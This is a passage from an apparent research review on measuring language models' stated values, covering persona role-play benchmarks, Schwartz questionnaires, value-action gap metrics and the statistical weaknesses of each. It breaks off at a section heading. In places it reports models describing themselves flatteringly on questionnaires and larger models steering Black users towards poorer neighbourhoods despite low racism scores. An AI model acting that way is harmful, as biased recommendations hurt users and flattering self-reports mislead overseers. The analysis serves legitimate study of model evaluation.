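A benchmark first released in November 2025 measures this dependence for the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, each model answered every item ten times in each of 100 roles. The benchmark separates two kinds of variation. For persona p and question q, let u_pq be the standard deviation of the ten answers. Moral robustness is the reciprocal of its average over all personas P and questions Q:

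R = 1/ū, with ū = Σ_p Σ_q u_pq / (|P||Q|).

Moral susceptibility is based on each persona's average answer to a question. If s_q is the standard deviation of these averages across personas, then

S = Σ_q s_q / |Q|.

In practice, the benchmark calculates S within equal-sized groups of personas and averages the results, which also gives a standard error. The original version rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an average model. The figures below come from the revised version and aren't rescaled.

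| Family | Models | Robustness R | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | 107.7; 92.0 | 0.75; 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash; Flash Lite | 10.0; 27.7 | 1.04; 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | full; Mini; Nano | 14.5; 11.3; 12.3 | 0.82; 0.83; 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | full; Mini | 9.8; 12.9 | 0.79; 0.66 |
| Llama 4 | Maverick; Scout | 4.4; 4.6 | 0.71; 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | V3; V3.1 | 3.3; 4.1 | 0.70; 0.79 |
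| Grok 4 | full; Fast | 3.3; 3.3 | 0.77; 0.92 |

Robustness depends almost entirely on the model family, which explains 96% of the variance when the two GPT-4 rows count as one family. Family also explains about 97% of the variance in ū, so the finding isn't an artifact of using R, a reciprocal that gives Claude very high values. Model size had no systematic effect on robustness. Susceptibility varied much less between models and showed no family pattern, though larger models tended to be slightly more susceptible than smaller ones in the same family. Grok 4 Fast is an exception if it is the smaller Grok model, as its name suggests.

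A "robust" model repeats its answer when the role and the question stay the same. The name is slightly misleading, because it doesn't mean that the model resists personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ū is about 0.009, roughly what we would see if, in 3% of cases, one answer in ten differed by one point, and in the rest all ten were identical. Yet changing the role moved its answers about as much as it moved the other models' answers. Across all 15 models, S averages 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 5.

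A persona can completely change the order of the foundations. Without one, the models averaged 4.41 for fairness and 4.11 for care, but 2.55 for authority and 1.95 for purity. For one persona, authority came first at 4.58, followed by purity at 4.40, while fairness came last at 3.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played its roles most steadily, had an odd profile without a persona. It scored exactly 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, and its care score was the lowest of any model by a wide margin. Its answers without a persona therefore revealed very little about its own priorities.

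According to the benchmark paper, robustness is determined by the training after pre-training, which developers do differently, and susceptibility by pre-training, for which they use similar text. This is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between finished models. Measuring the same model before and after the later training would test it directly. The reported relation between robustness and susceptibility also changed when the paper was revised. In the original version, which included three GPT-5 models, more robust models were also somewhat more susceptible. In the revised version, which replaced those three with two Llama 4 models, there was little relation.

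### Do induced values change behaviour?

Hyland and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that it valued, or didn't value, each of Schwartz's ten values, then asked how well each questionnaire item reflected "the personality style that has been given to you". Compared with a persona described only as neutral, the score for each named value rose when the prompt affirmed it and fell when the prompt rejected it. This experiment is close to a comprehension check. It tested only questionnaire answers, and a persona that changes nothing else is of little use for simulating people.

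The value's name probably influenced the answers more than the three descriptive words that followed it, because some of those words made little sense. The persona that didn't value power was "characterised by weakness, knowledge, fairy", yet its answers shifted towards universalism and benevolence, as the theory predicts. The persona meant to reject achievement, described with "state, incapable, stupid", failed because nearly all its answers were at the bottom of the scale.

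In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven open models, from Flan-T5 to Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, a two-sentence description of a person who holds one of the ten values. The models then answered the PVQ-40 and five instruments about behaviour and personality. The fit to the human circle was again good, with misfits of roughly 0.12 to 0.26 on a similar measure, so the earlier finding also holds for models from 2025.

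The ten personas were combined into a population using research in which about 53% of people had no dominant value. Average similarity to the human circle was highest, at .83, when the model without a value prompt represented this group, compared with .79 when all ten personas counted equally. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the model's default answers are a reasonable substitute for those of a person with no strong leaning.

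The researchers calculated how each value correlated with each behaviour in the simulated population and compared this pattern with the pattern in human studies. The two patterns correlated at .78 for a game about sharing money with charity, .73 for everyday behaviour, .64 for personality, .45 for choosing charitable causes and .39 for helpfulness.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The comparison ignores the size of the correlations, so the patterns can match perfectly even if the model's personas act on their values far more predictably than people do. Most of the behaviour also consists of further questionnaire answers. A model that has just been told it values status and control will report doing what such a person does. The charity game is closer to a real choice, but no money changes hands. *Human Values Matter* (2026) instead gives Schwartz's values to GPT-4o agents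 in a simulated community, where they can invest resources and interact with other residents.

In another experiment, more relevant to value rankings, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of a person with a completed PVQ-40, so the model had to infer the person's priorities from the ratings. The average match with human value-behaviour patterns fell from .59 to .42. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as before (.68, compared with .66), but Qwen3-235B dropped from .56 to .17. A full set of value ratings in the context window therefore guided GPT-OSS-120B's later answers but hardly guided Qwen3-235B's.

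Questionnaires may also exaggerate the effect of personas. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites research in which personas explained a sizeable share of the variation in models' survey answers but had little effect on how models labelled texts. Song and colleagues found that the shifts personas caused in questionnaire answers didn't carry over to generated text. How much questionnaire answers differ between personas can also depend on an extra instruction. In pilot runs for *Plausible but Not Valid*, several models playing survey respondents mostly chose the midpoint until the prompt told them to use the full scale and not to adjust their answers to look good.

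### Countries as personas

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a prompt mentions a country affects a model's answers. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of country and language. One prompt used the country's language without naming the country. The others said the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

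For each question, they measured how far the answer moved from the model's English answer with no country specified, and whether it moved closer to the answers of the country's people. The gain is the reduction in distance to those people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4: shift | gain | Claude Sonnet 4.6: shift | gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.105 | −0.010 |
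| User from the country | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| Model answers as if from the country | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| Forecast of somebody's answer | 0.261 | 0.073 | 0.209 | 0.019 |

Like GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen came closest to a country's people when asked for a forecast, and less close when they played somebody from there. GPT-5.4's forecasts removed about 21% of the original distance, and its role-play removed about 9%. For three of the four models, then, a forecast is a better way than a persona to find out what the model knows about a population. Forecasts helped most with religion. They helped GPT-5.4 much less for the United States (0.025), Canada (0.018) and Great Britain (0.010).

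The shifts probably overstate the influence of the prompt. Judging by the number of responses, each model answered each question once per prompt and country, so every shift includes some run-to-run variation. The distances also can't fall to zero when a single answer represents a divided population. If half a country chooses one end of a scale and half the other, any single answer is at a distance of 0.5.

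The prompt that mentions the user's country matters most for describing a model, because it doesn't assign a role. If a model answers for itself, its answers about God or work shouldn't depend on the user's nationality. GPT-5.4's answers shifted by 0.166 with this prompt, only slightly more than with the language alone, so mentioning the country may have had little additional effect. But an assistant might reasonably adapt to its user, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should.

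### Are the answers without a persona the model's own?

A model given no persona prompt still answers as a persona, the assistant that its developer trained it to be. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats this assistant as one persona among many. It compares the internal activations of three open models in their default role with their activations when they play characters such as an editor or a jester. On this view, the ranking a model gives as the assistant is no more its own than the ranking it gives when prompted to play a character such as Gandalf.

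The assistant persona still has a special status because users get it unless they ask for another. Its ranking describes a real feature of the product, and researchers can check it against the product's behavior. But a company that builds a service on the model can replace this persona with a few lines of text, and the ranking may then no longer apply.

Priorities that stay the same across many roles are more likely to be the model's own. The high ranks for tolerance and nature in the experiments by Rozen and colleagues may be examples, since they appear in averages over people with very different values. But the models could also be wrong about what people care about. Asking the same models to forecast the average person's answers would help separate these explanations. If the forecasts also put nature too high, the models are probably wrong about people. If only the role-play and default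 answers do, the preference is more likely to be the model's. Rozen and colleagues didn't collect such forecasts, and Wedgwood and colleagues didn't rank values. On present evidence, it is more accurate to call the default answers "the default assistant's stated ranking" than "the model's values".

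## Do the answers show a disposition or recognition of the question?

A model that rates all four benevolence portraits 6 gets the same questionnaire score whatever its reason. It may have a stable tendency, or disposition, to put other people's welfare first, which would also affect how it answers ordinary requests. It may instead recognise that all four portraits describe kindness and treat them alike for that reason. Or it may give these answers without connecting them to any value, because agreeing with a kind statement looks better than disagreeing.

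The explanations lead to different predictions. If the answers come from a disposition, the same priorities should appear when nobody asks the model about itself. If they come from recognising the value, they should become less consistent when the wording hides the value. If the model gives whatever answer looks good, hiding the value should make little difference as long as one answer still looks better. More than one explanation can be true, since training a model to be helpful could change both its behaviour and how it describes itself.

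### Answers that look good

Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show a human-like social desirability bias in surveys. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* examines newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 45 questionnaires. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. If two models differ on a questionnaire about empathy, they therefore tend to differ in a predictable way on questionnaires about mindfulness or the need for certainty too.

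Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items to help establish what the component measures. Among other things, they rated how good agreeing with an item would make a respondent look and how much of an inner life it would imply. Both ratings helped predict how an item related to the component (standardised coefficients were −0.41 for desirability and 0.23 for inner life). Models at one end tended to agree with flattering items and deny inner experiences, and models at the other end did the reverse. GPT-5.4-Pro was at the flattering end with a score of −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. A questionnaire that psychologists use to detect overly favourable self-descriptions had an absolute correlation of .91 with the component.

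The students' ratings explained only 22% of the differences between items, so desirability explains at most part of the component. The 47.1% figure may also be partly due to the scoring. The researchers weighted each questionnaire's items to capture the main pattern of differences between models instead of using its normal scoring key, and this probably makes a common pattern easier to find.

The component describes differences between models, so it can't explain why nearly all of them rank benevolence above power. But if one model has a larger gap between benevolence and power than another, the reason may be that the first model describes itself more favourably in general.

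A desirable answer can also be accurate. An assistant that helps people should rate the portrait of a helpful person highly, but one that is only flattering itself would give the same rating. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence other than the model's description of itself.

### Ratings compared with everyday answers

Song and colleagues looked for such evidence in the probabilities that eight open models give to answers to everyday questions. They took the questions and answers from *Value Portrait*, for which Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. In all, 681 people filled in the PVQ-21 and rated how similar answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each answer. An answer counts as a power answer, for example, if its similarity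 ratings have a correlation of at least .30 with the raters' PVQ-21 scores for power.

For each question, Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would write each of the five answers. The score of a value c is

score(c) = (1/|S_c|) Σ_s (1/|R_c,s|) Σ_r log P(r | s),

where S_c is the set of questions with at least one answer linked to the value, R_c,s is the set of those answers to question s, and P(r | s) is the probability that the model would write answer r word for word. These probabilities are tiny, so their logarithms are large negative numbers, and a score closer to zero means that the model is more likely to give that kind of answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, benevolence scored −161.8 and hedonism −204.9.

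The table gives the Spearman correlations between the resulting rankings. The last column uses an alternative score that averages the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens instead of adding them up.

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and answer probabilities | PVQ-40 and probabilities per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .94 | .26 | .15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .88 | .10 | −.36 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .81 | .27 | −.08 |
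| GPT-OSS-20B | .42 | .26 | .13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .90 | .72 | .55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .46 | .45 | −.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | .67 | .52 | .14 |
| Qwen3-30B | .85 | −.08 | −.58 |
| Mean | .74 | .31 | −.04 |

On average, the two questionnaires agree at .74, but the answer probabilities agree with the PVQ-40 at only .31 and with the PVQ-21 at .28. Part of the agreement between the questionnaires is unsurprising, since many of their portraits are nearly the same. Even so, Song and colleagues have good evidence that a model's questionnaire ranking is a poor guide to the ranking from its answer probabilities.

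It is less clear that the other ranking, based on answer probabilities, shows the model's real priorities, because it depends heavily on answer length. Every additional token makes an answer less probable. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1.5, an answer 20 tokens longer scores 30 points lower, which is more than the 27 points between Qwen3-235B's highest and lowest values. Scoring per token removes this penalty, and the average agreement with the PVQ-40 falls from .31 to −.04. Song and colleagues point out that the questionnaire results don't match the probabilities under either method. But for Qwen2.5-7B, one method gives a correlation of .45 with the PVQ-40 and the other gives −.27, so the two can't both be measuring the same disposition well.

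Whether models favour benevolence in everyday answers also depends on the scoring method. With the summed scores, benevolence comes first for seven of the eight models and second for the other, and universalism is in the top three for seven. These results appear to support the questionnaires, at least about the top of the ranking, but the per-token scores do not. The researchers' measure of agreement, which gives extra weight to the top values, averages .81 with the summed scores and .55 with the per-token scores, while a random order would average about .59. Benevolence may therefore have come first because the benevolent answers were shorter.

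Power ranks last on the PVQ-40 for seven of the eight models but averages about sixth when values are ranked by summed probabilities. Song and colleagues note that it rises in all eight models. But a value in last place can't fall, so even a random second ranking would usually raise it.

A better score would compare answers to the same question. The formula averages over a different set of questions for each value, from nine for self-direction to 45 for power, and some questions have less predictable answers than others. Subtracting the average log-probability of a question's five answers from the log-probability of each answer would remove that difference.

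### The limits of fixed answers

The models also didn't write the five fixed answers that this method scores for each question. To check whether those answers were plausible, Song and colleagues had each model write ten answers of its own to every question, then ranked all 15 by probability. The most probable fixed answer had a median rank of fourth.

The results for individual models are less reassuring. For both Gemma models, the best of the five fixed answers had a median rank of 11th, which means that on at least half of the questions, all ten of the model's own answers were more probable than any fixed answer. For these models, the method compares answers they would hardly ever give. For four other models, including both versions of GPT-OSS, the best fixed answer usually ranked first, though a short fixed answer could outrank a model's own longer one because of its length. Song and colleagues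 describe their score as between a questionnaire and free writing, and they recommend that researchers also study open-ended answers.

They also checked whether questionnaire scores predict anything about these everyday answers in people. They used one group of participants to link answers to values and another to test the links. People gave higher ratings to answers that fitted their PVQ-21 scores, and the relation was statistically clear but very weak, with a partial correlation of .06. So the questionnaire and the everyday answers have something in common, but we can't infer from this how closely the two rankings should agree. Most participants rated answers to only eight questions, which is too few to rank one person's values, so we don't know whether a person's two rankings would agree more closely than the models' did (.31). Participants also rated answers written by someone else, and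 the models' probabilities have no exact human equivalent.

Some of the links between answers and values are probably wrong. With about 46 raters, an answer unrelated to a value still reaches a correlation of .30 about 2% of the time. There are 520 answers and ten values, or 5,200 pairs, so chance alone could produce up to about 110 of the dataset's 286 links. Wrong links make any ranking based on them noisier, which lowers its agreement with the questionnaires even if a model's priorities are stable.

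### Can models tell what an item measures?

On the PVQ-40, models give similar ratings to portraits of the same value. Song and colleagues measured this with eta-squared, the share of the variation between items that depends on which value each item belongs to. It averaged .53, compared with .23 when they assigned items to values at random. Only GPT-OSS-20B, at .20, was below the random level.

The everyday answers showed no such pattern. Eta-squared for the models' probabilities was about .04, no higher than for random assignment. Scoring per token didn't reveal a pattern either, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. People's ratings of the same answers did show a pattern, with an eta-squared of .084, compared with .023 for random assignment. The links between answers and values therefore contain some real information that the models' probabilities don't reflect.

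To explain the difference, Song and colleagues tested whether models can recognise what an item measures. They showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a value or personality trait, then asked whether the item measured it. They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true matches it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The average was .69 for the PVQ-40 and .72 for the PVQ-21, but only .09 for the everyday answers.

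These figures aren't directly comparable, because true matches are rarer among the everyday answers. A model that always replied "yes" would score about .18 on the PVQ-40 and about .1 on the everyday answers. The question about the everyday answers was also stricter, because it asked whether the item "primarily" measured the value. Even allowing for both differences, the models could usually identify the value behind a portrait but did no better on the everyday answers than if they had replied "yes" every time.

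A model that can identify which value an item measures when asked may not use that ability when it fills in the questionnaire. People can also see that a portrait of someone who wants to be rich is about wealth, and psychologists don't dismiss their answers for that reason. A more direct test is to vary how recognisable the items are and see whether the answers change.

### Hiding the value

Song and colleagues rewrote all 40 portraits to describe concrete behaviour instead of naming what matters to the person. For example, someone who believes in following rules even when no one is watching became someone who waits at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. Someone who likes surprises and wants an exciting life became someone who would rather open an unmarked envelope than be told what is inside.

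If consistent answers come from recognising the value, the rewritten items should produce less consistent ones. Eta-squared fell from .53 to .43 on average, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the change wasn't statistically significant (p = .078). When the researchers rewrote a personality questionnaire in the same way, eta-squared fell in all eight models, from .49 to .24 (p = .004). They call the evidence strong for personality and suggestive for values.

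The test for values was weak because the rewriting removed obvious words, but the models could still work out most of the values from the behaviour. Their average F1 for recognising the value fell only from .70 to .63. But a program that compares the meanings of texts matched just 42.5% of the rewritten portraits to the right value, compared with 77.5% of the originals.

More important for value rankings, the study also found that the ranking from the rewritten portraits correlated at .72 on average with the ranking from the originals, about as high as the correlation between the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21. Replacing the familiar wording therefore changed the stated order little, so the models probably had not just memorised answers to the published items. Agreement with the answer probabilities rose from .31 to .42, so the obvious wording may account for part of the gap but probably not most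 of it.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Training after pre-training could make a model answer questions about values more consistently without changing what it does elsewhere. To test this, Song and colleagues compared four models with the pre-trained versions they were made from. Pre-trained models often don't follow questionnaire instructions, so the researchers read both versions' answers from their next-token probabilities.

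With the original portraits, instruction tuning raised eta-squared in all four pairs, from .42 to .61 on average. With the rewritten portraits, the average was .45 both before and after tuning. We would expect this pattern if the training mainly strengthened responses to recognisable statements of a value. But with four pairs, the smallest possible p-value in the test is .0625, so even a perfectly consistent result can't reach the usual threshold of .05.

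The training also raised benevolence by 1.08 points on average and universalism by 0.98, although neither changed much for Qwen2.5-7B. It changed the probabilities of everyday answers in similar ways across the four pairs, but these changes had little relation to the changes on the PVQ-40. A researcher who compared only the questionnaire results before and after training would therefore have misjudged how the training affected which everyday answers the models favoured.

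Recognition can't come from instruction tuning alone. The pre-trained versions already answered more consistently than chance on the original portraits in three of the four pairs, and on the rewritten ones in all four. A model trained only to predict text may have learned that somebody who likes adventures probably likes surprises too.

### Why personas work on the questionnaire

The same knowledge could explain why models imitate groups of people well on questionnaires. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, a man, a woman, a young person or somebody with right-wing views. They compared the resulting change in the ten value scores with how the same group differs from others in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

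| Persona | PVQ-40 | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| Below university level | .53 | −.40 |
| University education or above | .10 | .35 |
| Mean | .60 | −.03 |

For most personas, the PVQ-40 scores shifted in roughly the right direction, but the shifts were about three times as large as the real differences between people. The answer probabilities showed no overall match.

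The opposite signs within most pairs probably arise because both personas change a model's answers in the same way. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a shared change will resemble the human difference for one sex and contradict it for the other by a similar amount. Figures of −.59 and .62 therefore suggest that the male and female personas had much the same effect on the model, and the political personas fit this too. Subtracting the scores for one persona from those for its opposite would remove the shared effect and show whether any group-specific effect remains. As they stand, the results support the view that the questionnaire brings out what a model knows about groups, and that little of this knowledge affects how it would answer an everyday question.

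### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compares models' questionnaire scores with their behavior on tasks closer to what users request. The researchers gave the MFQ-30 and established questionnaires on sexism and racism to 17 models, ranging from small versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked how changes that shouldn't matter affected the answers.

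An average of 88% of the MFQ answers stayed the same when a question mark replaced the colon at the end of the prompt, but only 58% did when the order of the answer options was reversed. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the share fell from 97% to 47%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell only from 67% to 62%, so most of its changes probably came from random variation between runs. Neither a disposition nor recognition of the value explains why an answer would depend on the order of the options, so some answers evidently depend on something simpler, such as a preference for a particular position.

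Scores on different questionnaires were correlated as they are in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), though with only 17 models this is just short of statistical significance.

The scores did not predict the models' behaviour in three tasks. To test sexism, the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes in reference letters the models wrote for men and women. To test racism, they compared how well-off the neighbourhoods were that the models recommended to Black and white users. To test morality, they had the models give advice on 227 dilemmas, each concerning one moral foundation. The correlations between test score and behaviour were weakly positive at best, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Models that looked less racist on the questionnaire tended to steer Black users towards poorer neighbourhoods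 more strongly.

This is an important warning about using the questionnaires to certify that a model is fair, but the tasks have problems too. The list of supposedly feminine words for the reference letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" where a letter about a man uses "him" or "his", so part of the sexism score reflects English grammar. The models' average scores for the letters also range only from 1.42 to 1.75, which makes it hard for any test to predict their order.

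The scores for the housing task vary much more, but they may partly measure knowledge. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had a gap of almost zero between Black and white users. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew steadily with size, from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.21 for the one with 72 billion. A model can steer people towards richer or poorer neighbourhoods only if it has learned which ones are which, so a small gap may reflect ignorance rather than fairness. If larger models have also learned more about which questionnaire answers are acceptable, greater knowledge would produce the negative correlation that the researchers found. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's questionnaire answers reflect its own tendencies, although the large models' behaviour is no less harmful.

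The researchers also suggest that the mismatch may arise because a direct question about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. This explanation probably applies less to Schwartz's values, since a portrait of somebody who likes surprises isn't sensitive.

### Would everyday items work better?

The answer probabilities come from items that are less recognisable than the PVQ's, and the model is not asked to rate anything. Han and colleagues helped to separate the effects of these two differences by asking 44 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to rate on a six-point scale how similar each everyday answer was to their own thoughts. They averaged the ratings over six versions of the prompt and centred them. This is still a self-report, but the value behind each item is hard to identify.

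Most of the models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction and lowest on tradition, power and achievement. Huang and colleagues' PVQ-40 results had the same bottom three and two of the same top three. Models can therefore rank similar values highest and lowest without obvious wording, which counts against the idea that they do so only by recognising which value each portrait measures.

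It doesn't rule out the possibility that models favor answers that look good. A model may give a low rating to a selfish answer to a letter about a family quarrel because the answer looks bad, without connecting it to the values of power or achievement. Han and colleagues themselves suggest that the pattern comes from training that promotes ethical or socially desirable responses.

Internal consistency across the models was high, with alpha between .76 for tradition and .96 for power. But alpha rises with the number of items. If the power score used the 64 linked answers that Song and colleagues later counted, an alpha of .96 implies an average correlation of only about .27 between items. A general tendency to give high ratings could produce part of that correlation.

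The way the researchers selected the everyday items is a further weakness. An answer qualifies only if people with different values disagree about it. Nearly everyone approves of kindness, so kind answers rarely qualify, which may be why only 11 questions have an answer linked to benevolence, compared with 45 for power. When Han and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence well, but it seems at least as likely that the items measure benevolence poorly, perhaps because there are so few of them.

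The wording of the items may matter more when a model plays a role. In people, conformity, tradition and security become steadily more important with age. GPT-4o didn't reproduce this pattern when it played people of different ages and rated the everyday answers, but the open models came close to the human age differences on the PVQ-40. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but it fits the idea that portraits help a model play a role when they make the value obvious.

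### Values from models' own text, and forced choices

Instead of using questionnaires, researchers could look for values in what models write, or derive a new list of values from that text rather than using Schwartz's. This is closer to ordinary use, but someone has to decide which value a text expresses. Han and colleagues found that this is difficult. They sampled two datasets in which people or models had labelled texts with Schwartz's values, and checked whether people who held the labelled value found the text more similar to their own thoughts. Only 5% of the sampled items in one dataset and 10% in the other passed. When they asked GPT-4o to write answers expressing a particular value, only about 11% of the answers passed the same test.

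These percentages probably exaggerate how often the labels are wrong, because a text can clearly express kindness without appealing more to people who value benevolence than to everyone else. But the percentages do show that a reader's label doesn't establish a link between a text and people's actual priorities, so a ranking based on labelled text needs its own evidence of validity.

A list of values derived from models' text or answers would fit chatbots better than one based partly on the needs of living bodies, but the main pattern in that text or those answers may not be a value. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the pattern that best distinguished the models combined flattering self-description with a tendency to claim an inner life. Researchers who derive a new value system would have to show that its dimensions predict something other than more answers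 of the same kind.

Forced choices make ties less likely, but a model may still choose an answer because it looks good. If the choice is between helping a friend and getting rich, the better-looking answer is as obvious as it is on a rating scale. The order of the options can also influence the choice, as it did for Llama-3-8B in Du and colleagues' scenarios.

To reduce the influence of social desirability, the options in each pair would have to look equally good. Researchers could first have people rate the desirability of short value statements, then pair statements with similar ratings. This would work well for similar values, such as benevolence and universalism. It would be much harder for benevolence and power, because a statement about power that looks as good as one about kindness may no longer be about power.

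## How do value-action gap studies use the stated ranking?

In a study of the value-action gap, researchers measure the same model twice, once through the values it states and once through the actions it chooses or writes. If either measurement is poor, they can find a gap in a model that has none. Researchers measure stated values in very different ways, and some never compute a ranking of them.

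### Agreeing or disagreeing with one value at a time

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used their ValueActionLens method to test seven models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 scenarios, such as politics in the United States or health in Nigeria. In each scenario, the model rated its agreement with each of 56 values from Schwartz's list, such as social power, loyalty and choosing one's own goals, giving 7,392 value-scenario pairs.

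Shen and colleagues asked about every pair in eight ways, half in the style of the SVS and half in that of the PVQ. The model answered on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. They averaged the eight responses and reduced the result to agreement or disagreement. In a separate task, the model chose between two short descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

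The prompts tell the model to suppose it comes from the country in question, so the stated values belong to a national persona rather than the default assistant. The model also never has to say which of two values matters more. In one American scenario about religion, a model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticise its religious group in public when it disagreed with other members. Shen and colleagues count this as a gap. But a person who values loyalty might do the same if they value honesty more, and under Schwartz's theory that would be an ordinary trade-off.

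### Few mismatches but a low score

For GPT-4o-mini, the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in 1,144 of the 7,392 pairs, or 15.48%. Yet its "alignment rate" was only 0.564. This is an F1 score (maximum 1), which we can write as

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + mismatches).

TP is the number of pairs in which both answers fall into the positive class, the answer the researcher has chosen to look for. Shen and colleagues code agreement as 0 and disagreement as 1, so the positive class is disagreement. The formula therefore leaves out every pair in which the model agrees with a value and then picks the action that expresses it, although these pairs are by far the most common.

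The paper reports the two kinds of mismatch, and we can work out the rest from the F1 score of 0.564. The results are approximate because that score is an average over the 11 topics.

| GPT-4o-mini | Chose the action expressing the value | Chose the action rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated agreement | about 5,510 | 415 |
| Stated disagreement | 729 | about 740 |

With agreement as the positive class, the same answers would give an F1 of about 0.91. Both figures are correct. When GPT-4o-mini said it agreed with a value, it chose the matching action about 93% of the time, but when it said it disagreed, it chose the rejecting action only about half the time. Its stated disagreement was still informative, because it chose the rejecting action in only about 16% of all pairs. If its actions had been unrelated to its statements, the F1 with disagreement as the positive class would have been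 about 0.17.

The choice of positive class also changes which model looks most consistent. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Mismatches | F1, disagreement positive | F1, agreement positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.25% | .49 | .92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.69% | .43 | .92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.96% | .41 | .91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.48% | .56 | .91 |
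| Gemma 2 9B | 16.13% | .46 | .91 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 16.26% | .51 | .90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.22% | .18 | .89 |

GPT-4o-mini has the highest published alignment rate, but three other models have fewer mismatches. GPT-3.5's rate is very low mostly because of the actions it chose. It picked the action expressing the value in about 97% of all pairs, including about 90% of those where its stated answer was disagreement.

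Shen and colleagues recognise that reducing answers to yes or no loses information, so they also calculate an alignment distance,

D = |v − a|,

where v is the averaged and rescaled stated response and a is the same for the actions. For GPT-4o-mini, the distances were small for most values and large for a few, such as being independent and choosing one's own goals. This measure has a weakness of its own, because the stated side has four answers and the action side only two. If the rescaling spaces the four answers evenly from 0 to 1, a model that says "agree" instead of "strongly agree" scores 1/3. Even if it then chooses the matching action every time, its distance is 1/3, though it has done nothing inconsistent.

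### Stating values for the case at hand

In a later study, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked about values in the same situation in which the model then gave advice. Their framework, VALDI, uses 4,941 situations in which somebody wants guidance. For each one, they asked the model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. The model then wrote the advice, and another model labelled the values in the text.

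The stated answers were fairly stable, with 92.27% consistent when Rakshit and colleagues varied the prompt for GPT-4o-mini. To compare statements with advice, they used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. Without a reasoning step, the four models scored between .44 (Qwen3-8B) and .48 (Gemini 3 Flash), while random labels would have scored about .30. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the score fell for three of them, including GPT-4o, and rose slightly for Gemini.

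Macro-F1 has a similar problem to the alignment rate. Suppose a model says that its advice should encourage benevolence in every situation, and 90% of its replies do so while the rest don't mention benevolence. The F1 is about .95 for "encourage" but 0 for the other two answers, so the average is .32, hardly better than chance. Rakshit and colleagues report that benevolence and self-direction, which GPT-4o endorsed often, scored near the random baseline. They conclude that the model doesn't reliably carry these values into its replies, but the scoring could produce much of this result.

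The comparison also counts a reply that doesn't express a value as neutral towards it. When somebody is thinking of leaving a job, a model may reasonably answer "encourage" for security, achievement and benevolence, and then write a short reply about savings. Achievement and benevolence count as mismatches, although the advice contradicts neither. GPT-4o's average distance of .1685 is equivalent to about three of the ten values being one step apart in each situation, for example "encourage" in the statement and nothing in the reply. It would be useful to know how often GPT-4o discouraged a value after stating that it would encourage it, because that is much stronger evidence of a gap.

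### Choosing between two values

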